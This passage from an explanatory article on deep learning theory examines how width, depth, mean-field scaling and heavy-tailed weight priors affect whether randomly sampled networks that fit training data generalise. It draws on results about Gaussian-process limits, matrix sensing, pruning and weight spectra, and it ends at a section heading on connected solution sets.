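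Mingard also proves that an infinitely deep tanh network in the chaotic regime gives every function the same volume, so adding layers in this regime removes the preference for simple functions. With seven Boolean inputs, each of the 2¹²⁸ functions has a volume of 2⁻¹²⁸. For any training data, half of the volume that fits the data predicts 0 on a given unseen input and half predicts 1, so guess and check does no better on unseen inputs than tossing a coin.

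Mingard shows that a prior can also favour simple functions too strongly, which makes it underfit many targets. A very deep network in the ordered regime has this problem, because most of its parameter volume is on nearly constant functions. ReLU classifiers without biases avoid it, because the scale of their weights does not affect their predictions. For tanh networks, the same extra layers can strengthen or remove the preference for simple functions, depending on the weight variance.

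## The case that very wide networks lose the preference for good solutions

As a layer gets wider, the random contributions of its units average out, so random networks become more alike. Under standard scaling, they eventually become so alike that the training labels have no influence on the hidden layers. Alexander and colleagues prove that, in matrix sensing, guess and check with such wide networks does no better on unseen measurements than a network drawn without using the data. Defenders of width attribute this to the scaling, and reply that smaller output weights let very wide networks keep adapting.

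### The Gaussian-process limit

Consider a network with one hidden layer of k units. Under standard scaling, its output is

f(x) = (1/√k) × [a₁h₁(x) + … + aₖhₖ(x)]

where hᵢ(x) is the value of hidden unit i on input x, and the outgoing weights aᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. As k grows, the central limit theorem described earlier makes the outputs for any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. If its average is zero, its kernel describes it completely. The kernel is the covariance between the outputs for each pair of inputs.

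Pleiss and Cunningham, in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021), explain the limit by looking at one hidden layer at a time. If the outgoing weights are Gaussian, the output of a network with a fixed hidden layer is Gaussian at any width, with the kernel

K(x, x′) = (1/k) × [h₁(x)h₁(x′) + … + hₖ(x)hₖ(x′)]

In a narrow network, the kernel K differs from one random hidden layer to the next. With ReLU units and no biases, K(x, x) typically varies by about 22% at width 100 and 2.2% at width 10,000. At infinite width, almost every hidden layer has the same kernel, and Pleiss and Cunningham prove that a network is a Gaussian process exactly when this is true.

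The hidden layer affects the output distribution only through its kernel K. By Bayes' rule, observing the labels makes a hidden layer more probable if its kernel makes those labels more likely. When all hidden layers have the same kernel, the labels are equally likely under each of them, so the posterior over hidden layers is the same as the prior. The data change only the distribution of the outgoing weights. The same reasoning applies to each hidden layer of a deeper network, as long as the depth stays fixed while the width grows.

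### Matrix sensing in a very wide network

The theorem by Alexander and colleagues uses the matrix sensing task from the previous section, in which a network must recover a low-rank matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. The theorem covers any fixed depth and any activation, such as linear or tanh, that satisfies σ(−x) = −σ(x) and some mild smoothness conditions. The weights are independent and follow standard scaling. Their distribution must be symmetric, have finite moments and give positive probability to every region around zero, as Gaussian and uniform distributions do.

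If the measurements and the allowed training error stay fixed as the width k grows, the probability that a configuration that fits the measurements generalises converges to the probability that a configuration drawn without any data generalises. For Gaussian weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order 1/√k, so quadrupling the width halves the bound.

The proof shows that in the limit, the entries of the network's matrix become independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Alexander and colleagues test the network on weighted sums of these entries that are at right angles to all the training measurements. For such a matrix, sums at right angles to each other are independent, so fitting the training measurements gives no information about the test measurements.

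For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has rank one, its first row is (1, 2), and its second row starts with 2. The missing entry must be 4, because the second row is twice the first. When an infinitely wide network fits the three known entries, its fourth entry still follows a Gaussian centred on zero, exactly as if the other three were unknown.

With other activations, some entries can stay correlated. In a two-layer network with leaky ReLU units that multiply negative values by 0.2, the correlation between two entries in the same row is about 0.2 at infinite width. The known entries then carry a little information about the others, but not enough to recover a general rank-one matrix.

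Alexander and colleagues also trained two-layer networks of different widths, using the same 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements as in their depth experiment. A rank-one matrix of this size has nine degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements should be enough to identify it. Guess and check got worse as the width increased, until it was no better than a random draw. This also happened with leaky ReLU units, which the theorem does not cover. Gradient descent generalised well at every width with linear and tanh units, but less well with leaky ReLU.

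The theorem fixes the allowed training error before the width grows. This leaves an important gap, because at any given width, guess and check might still generalise if the training error is small enough. Alexander and colleagues rule this out only under much stricter assumptions. The constant in the 1/√k bound is also unspecified, so we cannot use the theorem to calculate how wide a network must be before guess and check fails.

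The comparison with gradient descent also depends on the size of the initial weights. Alexander and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about two-layer linear networks, which requires the initial weights to have a variance of at most order k^(−13.5). Their proof therefore compares guess and check under ordinary scaling with gradient descent from weights extremely close to zero. It shows that gradient descent with these small initial weights can succeed where guess and check fails.

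### Learning with fixed features

A Gaussian process can still generalise if its kernel relates new inputs to the training examples in a useful way. Its average prediction is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, where the outgoing weights have the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the labels. The hidden units are fixed features, and learning only sets their outgoing weights.

A simple model shows how much data this can take. Suppose a share p of the hidden units gives the correct answer, 1 or −1, on every input, and the rest output 1 or −1 at random. With n training examples, the smallest-weight solution gives each unit a weight in proportion to how well it matches the labels overall. A correct unit matches all n labels, so it contributes n to each of them, up to a common factor. A random unit contributes only 1 on average, because its agreements and disagreements on the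 other labels cancel. The correct units therefore supply this share of each fitted label:

pn / (pn + 1 − p)

If p is 2^(−C), the correct units supply more than half only once n exceeds about 2^C, which is about a million examples for C = 20 and about a trillion for C = 40.

On new inputs, the random units cancel out, so the average prediction is too small but still has the right sign. A classifier would therefore be right even with few examples. This is no longer true if we add units that compute a simpler function, which agrees with the correct answer on 75% of inputs. If these units are much more common than the correct ones but still a small share of the total, the average prediction follows the simpler function wherever the two disagree. The error then stays at 25% until the number of examples, n, reaches about two-thirds of 2^C, or about 700,000 when C = 20.

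Parity functions cause the same problem in an actual network. Suppose the network has 30 inputs, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of ten of them. A single hidden layer of ten ReLU units can compute this function. There are about 30 million ways to choose the ten inputs, and the resulting functions are uncorrelated with one another. A fully connected network's prior treats all inputs alike, so its kernel cannot favour the right ten.

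After n examples, the average prediction is a combination of n fixed functions, one for each example. Averaged over the possible targets, this combination can account for at most n/30,000,000 of the target's squared size. With a million examples, the squared error is therefore at least 96% of the error from always predicting zero. A single draw from the posterior has an even larger error on average.

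### Where performance peaks

In ordinary networks, extra width also adds capacity, which can hide any harm the width does. Pleiss and Cunningham separate the two effects using deep Gaussian processes, in which every unit of every layer is itself a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. With suitable kernels, these models can represent essentially any function even at width one. As they get wider, they converge to a single-layer Gaussian process, so width reduces their flexibility without adding capacity. In one example, a model of width one fitted a sudden step in the data, but wider models smoothed it out.

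Pleiss and Cunningham then tested two-layer models on six small regression datasets, with at most 1,000 training examples each. They sampled from the full posterior and measured the probability density the models gave to the correct test answers. Deep Gaussian processes usually did best at width one or two, and ordinary Bayesian networks at 8 to 16 units. Pleiss and Cunningham had tuned the settings to suit the infinite-width limit, which did not favour the narrow models.

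They also varied the depth while keeping the prior's mean and covariance fixed. Three-layer models beat the single-layer Gaussian process on five of the six datasets. For these models, depth improved performance in the same kind of test where width made it worse.

For networks trained in the usual way, the results depended on the strength of weight decay. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 units with strong weight decay. With very weak weight decay, wider networks did at least as well, and weaker decay tended to give better accuracy overall. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR10 with a standard level of weight decay did best at widths between 500 and 1,000. These results suggest that extra width hurts accuracy only under some training settings.

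Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) that the infinite-width limit sometimes does better than a finite network. On CIFAR10, the kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks beat trained networks with 2,048 units per layer. Averaging the predictions of several trained networks closed most of the gap, which suggests that the finite networks did worse mainly because of the randomness of their starting weights. For convolutional networks that average their features across the image before the final layer, the finite versions did better than the infinite ones.

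The loss of adaptation therefore matters more for some architectures and targets than for others. Lee and colleagues also used the Gaussian process's average prediction, which is more accurate than a typical random draw, so a good result for the kernel does not show that most of the weight configurations that fit the training data generalise well.

### Mean-field scaling

Mean-field scaling divides the sum over the last hidden layer by k instead of √k. This is equivalent to making the outgoing weights √k times smaller, so a random wide network's output is close to zero. The volume of configurations that reach a target of fixed size and the volume of hidden layers with an unusual kernel both shrink exponentially with width. Because they shrink at similar rates, the most probable way to fit the data changes the hidden layer as well as the outgoing weights.

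We can calculate this for one training input with a target of 2. Suppose each hidden unit's value on that input has a standard Gaussian distribution, and let q be the average square of these values, which is normally close to 1. For a wide layer, the probability of a given q is roughly

e^(−k(q − 1 − ln q)/2)

Given q, the probability of an output near 2 is roughly e^(−2k/q). Multiplied by the probability of q itself, this is largest when q is about 2.56. So even at very large widths, the average square of the hidden values is more than two and a half times its usual value in nearly all configurations that fit.

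Under standard scaling, the second exponent has no factor of k. Fitting the same target raises the average q by only about 3/k, which is 0.03 at width 100 and 0.0003 at width 10,000.

The calculation extends to matrix sensing with a two-layer linear network. Under mean-field scaling, the probability density at a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂, … falls roughly as

e^(−k[r(s₁) + r(s₂) + …])

where r(s) = q − 1 − ½ ln q and q = ½(1 + √(1 + 4s²)). For a rank-one matrix of overall size 2, the sum in the brackets is 1.09. For a rank-two matrix of the same size with two equal singular values, it is 1.31. At width 100, this makes the rank-one matrix about two billion times as probable, and the factor grows exponentially with width. Under standard scaling, the two matrices become equally probable as width grows.

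Very wide networks can therefore keep a preference for low rank if we scale their weights differently. The preference is weaker for small targets. For matrices of size 1, the factor at width 100 is only about 70. The preference is between individual matrices, so it does not guarantee that a network that fits the data recovers the target exactly.

Mean-field scaling also helps only if the outputs must reach a particular size. For a yes-or-no classifier with no output bias, only the sign of the output matters, so guess and check gives exactly the same results under both scalings. Changing the distribution's shape, as with the heavy-tailed priors in the next section, is another way to avoid the Gaussian limit.

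### From polynomial width to infinite width

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that mean-field networks keep their ability to learn as they become infinitely wide. The inputs are strings of d values, each 1 or −1, with all strings equally likely. The network has a fixed depth and a bounded activation, such as a sigmoid. The posterior multiplies the prior by e^(−kβE), where E is the mean squared training error and β sets how strongly errors count, so an imperfect fit is penalised but not ruled out. The factor of k gives the data more weight in wider networks.

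They measure a target's complexity by its reduced entropy s, which they define from the volume of configurations with a small enough squared error over all inputs. This volume falls roughly as e^(−ks), where k is the number of hidden units, so s is the drop in log volume per hidden unit. In the matrix example, 1.09 plays the same role as s.

The theorem concerns growth with d. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d, such as d³, whereas the number of possible inputs is 2^d. For a family of targets, one for each d, Vaintrob and Hänni prove that these conditions are equivalent:

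- An infinitely wide network learns the target from polynomially many examples.
- A network of polynomial width learns it from polynomially many examples.
- A network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, can compute it with little error.
- The reduced entropy is polynomial.

Parities meet the third condition, so an infinitely wide network can learn them from polynomially many examples under mean-field scaling, but needs more than polynomially many under standard scaling.

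Part of the proof copies a small network, with w units per layer, into a large one. Vaintrob and Hänni replace each unit with a large group of near-copies. Each unit in the large network then has to satisfy only about d + w + 1 constraints, mainly on its average connection to each group in the layer before. The remaining freedom in its weights hardly affects the output, because the units in each group have nearly the same value. The number of constraints per unit therefore stays the same however wide the large network gets, which keeps the reduced entropy low.

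The other part of the proof shrinks a large network. For each hidden layer, Vaintrob and Hänni split the possible patterns of values across inputs into a few directions with high variance and many with low variance. The total variance is at most 1, so at most 10,000 directions can each have a variance of 0.0001 or more. They keep a polynomial number of units, preserve those units' values in the high-variance directions, and replace their values in the low-variance directions with fresh random ones from the prior. This causes little error because the labels have almost no effect on the low-variance directions. The resulting network has polynomial width and closely matches the infinite one on every input.

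This match limits the amount of data needed. The infinitely wide network has infinitely many weights, but each function it typically learns is close to one that a much smaller network can compute. If the smaller network's training error reliably predicts its error on new inputs, the larger network's training error does too.

The exponents in these bounds grow in proportion to the number of layers. If each layer multiplied the required number of examples by the square of the number of inputs, a target with 100 inputs would need 10⁸ examples for two layers and 10⁴⁰ for ten. These are upper limits, and real deep networks may need far less data. But the theorem keeps the depth fixed, so it gives no reason to prefer a wide network to a deep one.

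The theorem also allows the number of examples to be a much higher power of d at infinite width than at polynomial width. Vaintrob and Hänni leave other finite widths to a companion paper and do not claim that ordinary training methods find the posterior they study.

### How far this conflicts with the witness bounds

The witness bounds guarantee that guess and check generalises in any network, however wide, given enough training examples. Alexander and colleagues show that it fails in a very wide network when the data stay fixed. Both results can hold because the number of examples the witness bounds require grows with width.

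Suppose a network learning the parity target has one hidden layer of k units, and each weight or bias takes one of 16 values, including those needed for parity. In the construction by Buzaglo and colleagues, copying the ten-unit solution into this network fixes 300 incoming weights, ten hidden biases, the output bias and all k outgoing weights, because the spare units' outgoing weights must be zero. To guarantee at most 10% error with 99% confidence, their bound requires about 36,500 examples at width 1,000 and about 28 million at width one million.

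With 36,500 examples, the guarantee stops applying once the network is wide enough. In the infinite-width limit, the average prediction still has more than 99% of its original squared error. This limit is for regression and the witness bound is for classification, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But they show that a small solution that guarantees success at one width can be of no help at a larger one.

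The result is similar for continuous weights. Madhow and Wang's error bound also grows with width, so it gives no guarantee if the width becomes infinite while the number of examples stays fixed.

The rank-one matrices in the width experiment have a very small witness, a linear network with a single hidden unit. But a 5 × 5 matrix allows only 25 independent measurements, so the amount of data cannot keep increasing as the network gets wider. The tests also differ, since the witness bounds apply to the error on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, whereas Alexander and colleagues test only what the training measurements leave undetermined.

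Under mean-field scaling, Vaintrob and Hänni reach a stronger version of the witness conclusion, because they need only a finite amount of data even at infinite width. They also start from a small network that computes the target, but they widen it by copying its units, so there are no spare units to switch off. Their result depends on a different prior and on a posterior that weights the data more heavily as width grows, so it does not support guess and check under standard scaling.

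The remaining conflict is about how much data is enough for networks of ordinary size. In experiments with binary weights, Pakman and colleagues find that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. This fits the idea that very wide random networks fail mainly when data are scarce.

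## Sparse solutions and the tails of the weight distribution

A small circuit inside a wide layer needs a few large weights, and near-zero weights connecting it to all the other units. Under standard scaling, a Gaussian prior makes every weight in a wide layer small, so such circuits have very little volume. Heavy-tailed priors give them far more, and some of these priors also stop wide networks from converging to Gaussian processes. The proofs about these priors are fairly clear, but the evidence from trained networks is harder to interpret.

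### Large weights in a wide layer

A layer of 100 units with 100 inputs each has 10,000 weights. Under standard scaling, their standard deviation is 0.1, so a weight larger than 1 in absolute value is more than ten standard deviations from zero. Under a Gaussian prior, each weight has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ of being this large, so we would expect to find one such weight in about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ layers.

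Now suppose the weights follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance. This distribution also peaks at zero, but its tails fall off as a power of the distance instead of exponentially. The probability of a weight more than x standard deviations from zero is

(2/π) × [arctan(1/x) − x/(1 + x²)]

which is close to 0.42/x³ when x is large. At x = 10 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, so a typical layer contains about four weights larger than 1.

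The difference grows with width. In a layer with N inputs, a weight of size 1 is √N standard deviations from zero, so its probability falls roughly as e^(−N/2) under the Gaussian but only as 1/N^1.5 under the Student t.

| Width | Gaussian probability | Student t probability | Large weights per layer (Student t) | Large weights per unit (Student t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 0.04 |
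| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻²¹⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 42 | 0.004 |

### The volume of a compact circuit

The earlier witness, with four units per layer, shows roughly how much these tails matter. In one layer of a network of width 100, the four chosen units have 16 incoming weights from the four chosen units in the previous layer and 384 from spare units. Suppose the circuit works if the 16 weights all have the right signs and magnitudes above 1, and the 384 are all within 0.01 of zero. The volume is then about 10⁻⁷⁹² under the Gaussian prior and 10⁻⁴⁰⁴ under the Student t prior. A real circuit would also need each large weight to be near a particular value, which would lower both figures.

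The small weights account for about a fifth of this gap, measured in powers of ten. The Student t distribution has a sharper peak as well as heavier tails, so it puts 12.6% of the weights within 0.01 of zero, compared with 8.0% for the Gaussian.

In a ReLU classifier without biases, only the relative sizes of a layer's weights matter, so we can look for the scale at which the circuit has the most volume. For the Gaussian, the volume rises to a maximum of about 10⁻⁶⁴² when the 16 weights are above about 0.5 and the spare ones are within 0.005 of zero. For the Student t, it rises to a maximum of about 10⁻¹²⁸ when the 16 weights are above about 20 and the spare ones are within 0.2 of zero. About 96% of Student t weights are that small anyway, so the spare units need hardly any restriction.

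The Gaussian prior's density depends only on the sum of the squared weights, so it does not penalise sparsity as such. A unit with one incoming weight of 1 and 99 of 0 has the same density as a unit with 100 weights of 0.1. Under the Student t prior, the first setting has about 10⁵⁶ times the density of the second. A heavy-tailed prior therefore increases the volume of targets that depend mostly on a few weights and reduces the volume of targets that need many moderate weights.

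### When an infinitely wide network stays non-Gaussian

The last column of the table shows why the Student t prior does not solve the problem of very large widths. As the layer widens, it gains large weights in total, but each unit has fewer of them. The central limit theorem still applies because the variance is finite, so *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) classes all weights with finite variance as light-tailed.

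*Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2020) uses stable distributions instead. A sum of independent draws from a stable distribution has the same shape as a single draw, after rescaling. An index α, between 0 and 2, sets how heavy the tails are. The Gaussian has α = 2 and the Cauchy distribution has α = 1. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x^α.

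To keep signals at a constant size, Favaro and colleagues divide the weights by N^(1/α) instead of √N. For Cauchy weights, the chance that a given weight exceeds 1 in absolute value is then about 0.64/N, so each unit has about 0.64 such weights on average at any width. Favaro and colleagues prove that the network's outputs converge to a stable process rather than a Gaussian one. The theorem requires an activation that grows more slowly than its input, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. They also remark that some stable weights stay large enough for single hidden units to represent features of the data, citing earlier work by Radford Neal. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) notes that such networks can serve as priors for reconstructing functions with sharp edges, which Gaussian processes tend to smooth out.

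When heavy-tailed weights are independent, though, a unit with a large weight to one output almost never has a large weight to another, so the outputs become independent as width grows. Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, avoid this by giving each hidden unit a random variance that all its outgoing weights share. If the largest of these variances shrinks to zero in every layer as the network widens, the limit is a Gaussian process. Otherwise it is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels, so the labels can still make some hidden layers more probable than others.

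Two of their examples show that heavy tails are neither sufficient nor necessary for this. In the first, the variances follow an inverse gamma distribution, which gives each weight a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the limit is still a Gaussian process. In the second, each unit has variance 1 with probability 2/N and variance 0 otherwise. The weights of the active units are ordinary Gaussians, but on average only two units are active at any width, and the limit is a mixture. In networks of the second kind, deleting all but the 1% of units with the largest variances causes an error that vanishes as width grows.

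### What this means for guess and check

The theorem that guess and check fails in very wide networks does not cover most of these priors. Alexander and colleagues require every moment of the weight distribution to exist, so the average of |w|^p must be finite for every power p. This rules out every Student t distribution and every stable distribution except the Gaussian. With three degrees of freedom, the network still becomes Gaussian as it widens, so their conclusion probably carries over. For the other priors, we can work out what should happen in simple cases of matrix sensing.

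Heavy tails alone do not restore the preference for low rank. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the rows are (1, 2) and (2, ?), and the true missing entry is 4. If a very wide two-layer linear network has Gaussian incoming weights and independent Cauchy outgoing weights, the rows of the matrix it computes are independent. The first row therefore gives no information about the second, and the missing entry is as likely to be −4 as 4.

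The prior with two active units on average does better. A linear network with this prior has exactly one active unit, and so a rank-one matrix, with probability 2e⁻², or 27%, at any large width. In the 5 × 5 task with 15 measurements, rank-one matrices have nine degrees of freedom, so the volume of those that fit within a tolerance ε shrinks as ε⁹, while for matrices of higher rank it shrinks as ε¹⁵. Cutting the tolerance to a tenth multiplies the odds in favour of rank one by about a million. If the measurements identify the matrix, guess and check with a tight enough tolerance should recover it even at infinite width.

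### Heavy tails from depth

Pleiss and Cunningham prove that even if every weight is Gaussian, the outputs of a random multilayer network have a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same covariance. Adding layers strengthens both features, and widening the layers weakens them.

A ReLU network with no biases makes the effect easy to calculate. With H hidden layers of N units and variance-preserving Gaussian weights, the average fourth power of an output exceeds its Gaussian value by a factor of

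(1 + 5/N)^H

With nine hidden layers, this is about 38 at width 10, 1.55 at width 100 and 1.05 at width 1,000. Like the collapse towards rank one, it depends roughly on the ratio of depth to width.

The heavy tails in a deep network's outputs have a different source from those in a heavy-tailed prior. If the signal in one layer happens to be strong, every unit in the next layer tends to have a large value, and the effect compounds from layer to layer. The units share this scale, so a large value does not mean that any one unit or weight stands out. They are therefore not evidence that compact circuits take up much of the network's weight space.

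### Adapting to an unknown target

Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, study how fast the posterior closes in on an unknown function as the data accumulate. For a function of d inputs with smoothness β (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), the best possible squared error from n noisy examples falls as

n^(−2β/(2β+d))

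With β = 2 and 100 inputs, halving the error takes about 67 million times as much data. If the function is a chain of simpler ones, each with the same smoothness and only two inputs, the exponent depends on 2 instead of 100, and halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data.

Choosing a network of the right size usually requires knowing the smoothness and this hidden dimension. Castillo and Egels prove that a ReLU network with heavy-tailed weights reaches the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, even when neither is known. Their conditions allow the Cauchy distribution and most Student t distributions.

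The prior makes almost all weights negligible without making large ones too improbable. One permitted scale for the weights is a little smaller than e^(−(ln n)²), which for a thousand examples is about 10⁻²¹. A Cauchy weight on this scale exceeds 1 with a probability of about 10⁻²¹, compared with roughly e^(−10⁴¹) for a Gaussian weight. Each large Cauchy weight therefore lowers the log prior probability by an amount that grows only as a power of ln n, so the posterior can include as many of them as the data justify.

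This theorem is the strongest theoretical support for heavy tails, because it concerns how closely typical draws from the posterior match the target. It does not exactly describe guess and check, because its posterior tolerates noise in the labels and gives the data slightly less weight than Bayes' rule would, which Castillo and Egels say is mainly for technical reasons. The theorem also does not prove that Gaussian weights do worse.

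### Subnetworks of random networks

According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, deleting the right weights from a large enough random network leaves a subnetwork that performs well without any training, even if the full network's outputs are useless. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Ramanujan and colleagues found such subnetworks for CIFAR10 in random convolutional networks. The best ones kept about half of the weights.

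A simple construction shows how large the random network has to be. To reproduce one weight of a target network, we can insert an extra layer that provides several random paths between the two units the weight connects, and keep a subset of paths whose strengths add up to roughly the target weight. If we keep only one path, we need on the order of 100 candidates to come within 0.01 of the target. But ten candidates have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and one of these will usually be close enough if the target weight is of moderate size.

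Half of the random paths out of a ReLU unit are useless because their first weight is negative, so each target unit needs about 20 intermediate units. A target network with four layers of four units needs a random network about 80 units wide and eight layers deep. Greater precision requires few extra paths, because each additional usable path doubles the number of subsets.

None of this means that the small network has a large volume, because deleting weights searches an enormous number of subnetworks and can succeed even when almost all of them are bad. Schoots and colleagues make a related point about the earlier experiment, whose published results include the best subnetworks found but not how often good ones of each size occur.

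Training can also exploit parts of a random network that happen to be useful from the start. In *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on parities of k out of d inputs. Suppose d is 100, k is 3 and each hidden unit starts with ten non-zero incoming weights. A unit then has a 1 in 1,348 chance of connecting to all three relevant inputs, so a layer of about 1,350 units contains one such unit on average. Gradient descent can find the relevant inputs from fewer examples if the layer contains units like this.

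Edelman and colleagues' theorem guarantees success with a width of order (d/s)^k and a number of examples of order d²(s/k)^(k−1), if each unit starts with s connections and s is large enough compared with k. For a parity of three inputs, halving s therefore multiplies the width by eight and divides the number of examples by four. They also trained wide networks with sparse starting weights on 16 real classification tasks with tabular data. Width and sparsity both improved accuracy, and some of the networks beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method for such data.

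Width can let gradient descent search for sparse features in parallel. Guess and check benefits much less from a unit that happens to match a useful feature, because it also draws the rest of the network at random, so the outgoing weights must emphasise that unit over more than a thousand others by chance.

### Pruning trained networks

If training ended at a compact circuit surrounded by spare units, the number of important weights should stay about the same as the network gets wider. Schoots and colleagues tested this by removing the smallest 2% of each layer's weights at a time, without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. For fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the results were as follows:

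| Width (relative to standard) | Weights | Share kept | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | about 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | about 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | about 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | about 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | about 622,000 |

The widest network kept more weights than any of the narrower networks started with. If it had needed only as many as the standard network, it would have kept 6% of its weights. In residual networks trained on CIFAR10, the share of weights kept stayed between 53% and 55% at every width tested.

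These trained networks clearly spread their computation over the available weights, but the experiment is a weak test of whether compact circuits have a large volume. The spare weights in a witness embedding can take any value and need not be small, so removing the smallest weights would damage the circuit while leaving many useless weights in place.

The starting weights may explain much of the result. Schoots and colleagues drew them from uniform distributions, in which the smallest half of the weights accounts for 12.5% of the sum of squares, whatever the width. If training roughly preserves the shape of the distribution, about the same share of weights will be expendable in every network. In line with this, networks that started from smaller weights kept a smaller share of them. The smallest half accounts for about 7% of the sum of squares under a Gaussian and 3% under a Student t distribution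 with three degrees of freedom, so heavier tails make a network easier to prune.

### Wide and sparse against narrow and dense

Sparsity also makes it possible to widen a network without adding weights. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, widened networks and then fixed a random selection of the weights at zero before training, so that the number of trainable weights stayed the same. These are the results for the ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNet:

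| Width of first layer | Dense: accuracy | Dense: weights | Sparse: accuracy | Sparse: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68.03% | 11.7 million | – | – |
| 128 | 70.22% | 45.7 million | 70.02% | 11.7 million |
| 181 | 70.91% | 90.7 million | 70.66% | 11.7 million |
| 256 | 71.89% | 180.6 million | 70.53% | 11.7 million |

At width 181, the sparse network achieved 91% of the dense network's improvement over the narrowest network, with about an eighth of the weights. At width 256, its accuracy fell slightly, including on the training data. The benefit was largest for small networks that could not fit the training data completely, but it also appeared in networks that could.

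Golubeva and colleagues also widened some layers while narrowing the ones between them, which brought almost no improvement. The number of weights was the same in both experiments, so the arrangement of the weights matters as well as the width.

Part of the gain from widening may come from removing a bottleneck. In a test on MNIST using networks with 3,970 weights and one hidden layer, a dense network of five units reached about 90% accuracy, and sparse networks of 80 or 160 units reached 96.3%. Linear networks also improved, to 92.7%, which Golubeva and colleagues take as evidence that the greater capacity of wide ReLU networks doesn't fully explain the gain. But a five-unit linear network has to tell ten digits apart using only five weighted sums of the pixels, which is very few, and widening removes that restriction too.

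Golubeva and colleagues propose that wide sparse networks do better because their kernel is closer to that of an infinitely wide network. For one hidden layer, they calculate that the best share of connections to keep is about

√(weights per input / (4 × number of inputs))

With 784 pixels and eight weights per pixel, this is 5%, which corresponds to a width of about 160. In the experiment, test error was lowest at roughly the width where the kernels were closest.

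This explanation conflicts with the idea that wide networks benefit from sparse solutions, because no single unit matters in the infinite-width limit. It also seems to conflict with the evidence that approaching the limit harms performance. The explanation and this evidence can both be right if very narrow networks are limited mainly by having too few or too noisy features, and very wide ones by features that cannot adapt. The zeros in this experiment are random and unrelated to the target, so the results provide little evidence about how much volume a compact solution has.

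### Heavy tails after training

The weight matrices of trained networks often have heavy-tailed spectra, meaning that a few of their squared singular values are far larger than the rest. A heavy-tailed spectrum does not require heavy-tailed weights, because many small, coordinated changes to the weights can also produce a large singular value. For example, a 100 × 100 Gaussian matrix with standard deviation 0.1 usually has a largest singular value of about 2. Adding 0.05 to every entry raises it to about 5, although each weight changes by only half a standard deviation.

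Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, ask why these spectra go with good performance. They derive a score from the final layer's weights that estimates how probable the training labels are, given the hidden features the network has learned. This is closely related to the fitting volume of the final layer. With the best choice of prior scale, the score is a constant plus

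½ ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

where both means are over the squared singular values, and lower scores are better. Two equal values of 1 add nothing to the constant, while values of 1.9 and 0.1 add 0.42. On this measure, then, an uneven spectrum is a disadvantage in itself.

The score had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy across a large set of ImageNet classifiers. For the Pythia and Qwen3.5 families of language models, the correlations were −0.66 and −0.77, but each family had only six models. Two unrelated rankings of six models would give correlations at least this strong in the expected direction about 9% and 5% of the time, respectively. The score failed for vision transformers and for networks that randomly switch off units before the final layer during training.

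Wilson and colleagues also fit the spectra with a distribution whose heaviness is the ratio of two parameters, κ and β, and prove that their score is best at an intermediate value of this ratio. At that ratio, raising κ improves the score further. But β has to rise along with κ, and a larger β makes the far tail fall off faster, so the improvement does not mean that a heavier distribution is always better.

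In two image classifiers, test error was lowest when the ratio reached its predicted best value. However, the prediction depends on a prior scale that Wilson and colleagues set using the epoch with the lowest test error. Under the fitted distribution, this choice guarantees that the predicted and actual ratios match at that epoch. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they have to tune the scale afterwards, and that deciding when to stop training would require a way to set it in advance.

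Other theories treat the tails as a product of learning. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) attributes them to a combination of complex correlations in the data and less randomness, both in training and in the directions of the weight matrices. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) links separate features of the spectrum to underfitting, overfitting and approximation error in two simple kinds of network. If structure in the data produces both the tails and the good predictions, the two will occur together without either causing the other. Wilson and colleagues compare existing models and stages of training, but do not change the tails independently of what the network has learned. In trained networks, heavy tails are therefore better established as a sign of good generalisation than as a cause of it.

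## Whether the solutions form one connected set

Solutions with the same total volume can lie in one region of weight space or be scattered over many. A set of configurations is connected if we can get from any member to any other by changing the weights continuously, without leaving the set. Extra width tends to connect a network's solutions, while extra depth can split them or raise the loss barriers between them. Connectedness and volume are separate properties, so this doesn't mean that wide networks have more good configurations. Connectedness mainly affects methods that move through weight space in small steps.

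### One hidden unit and two

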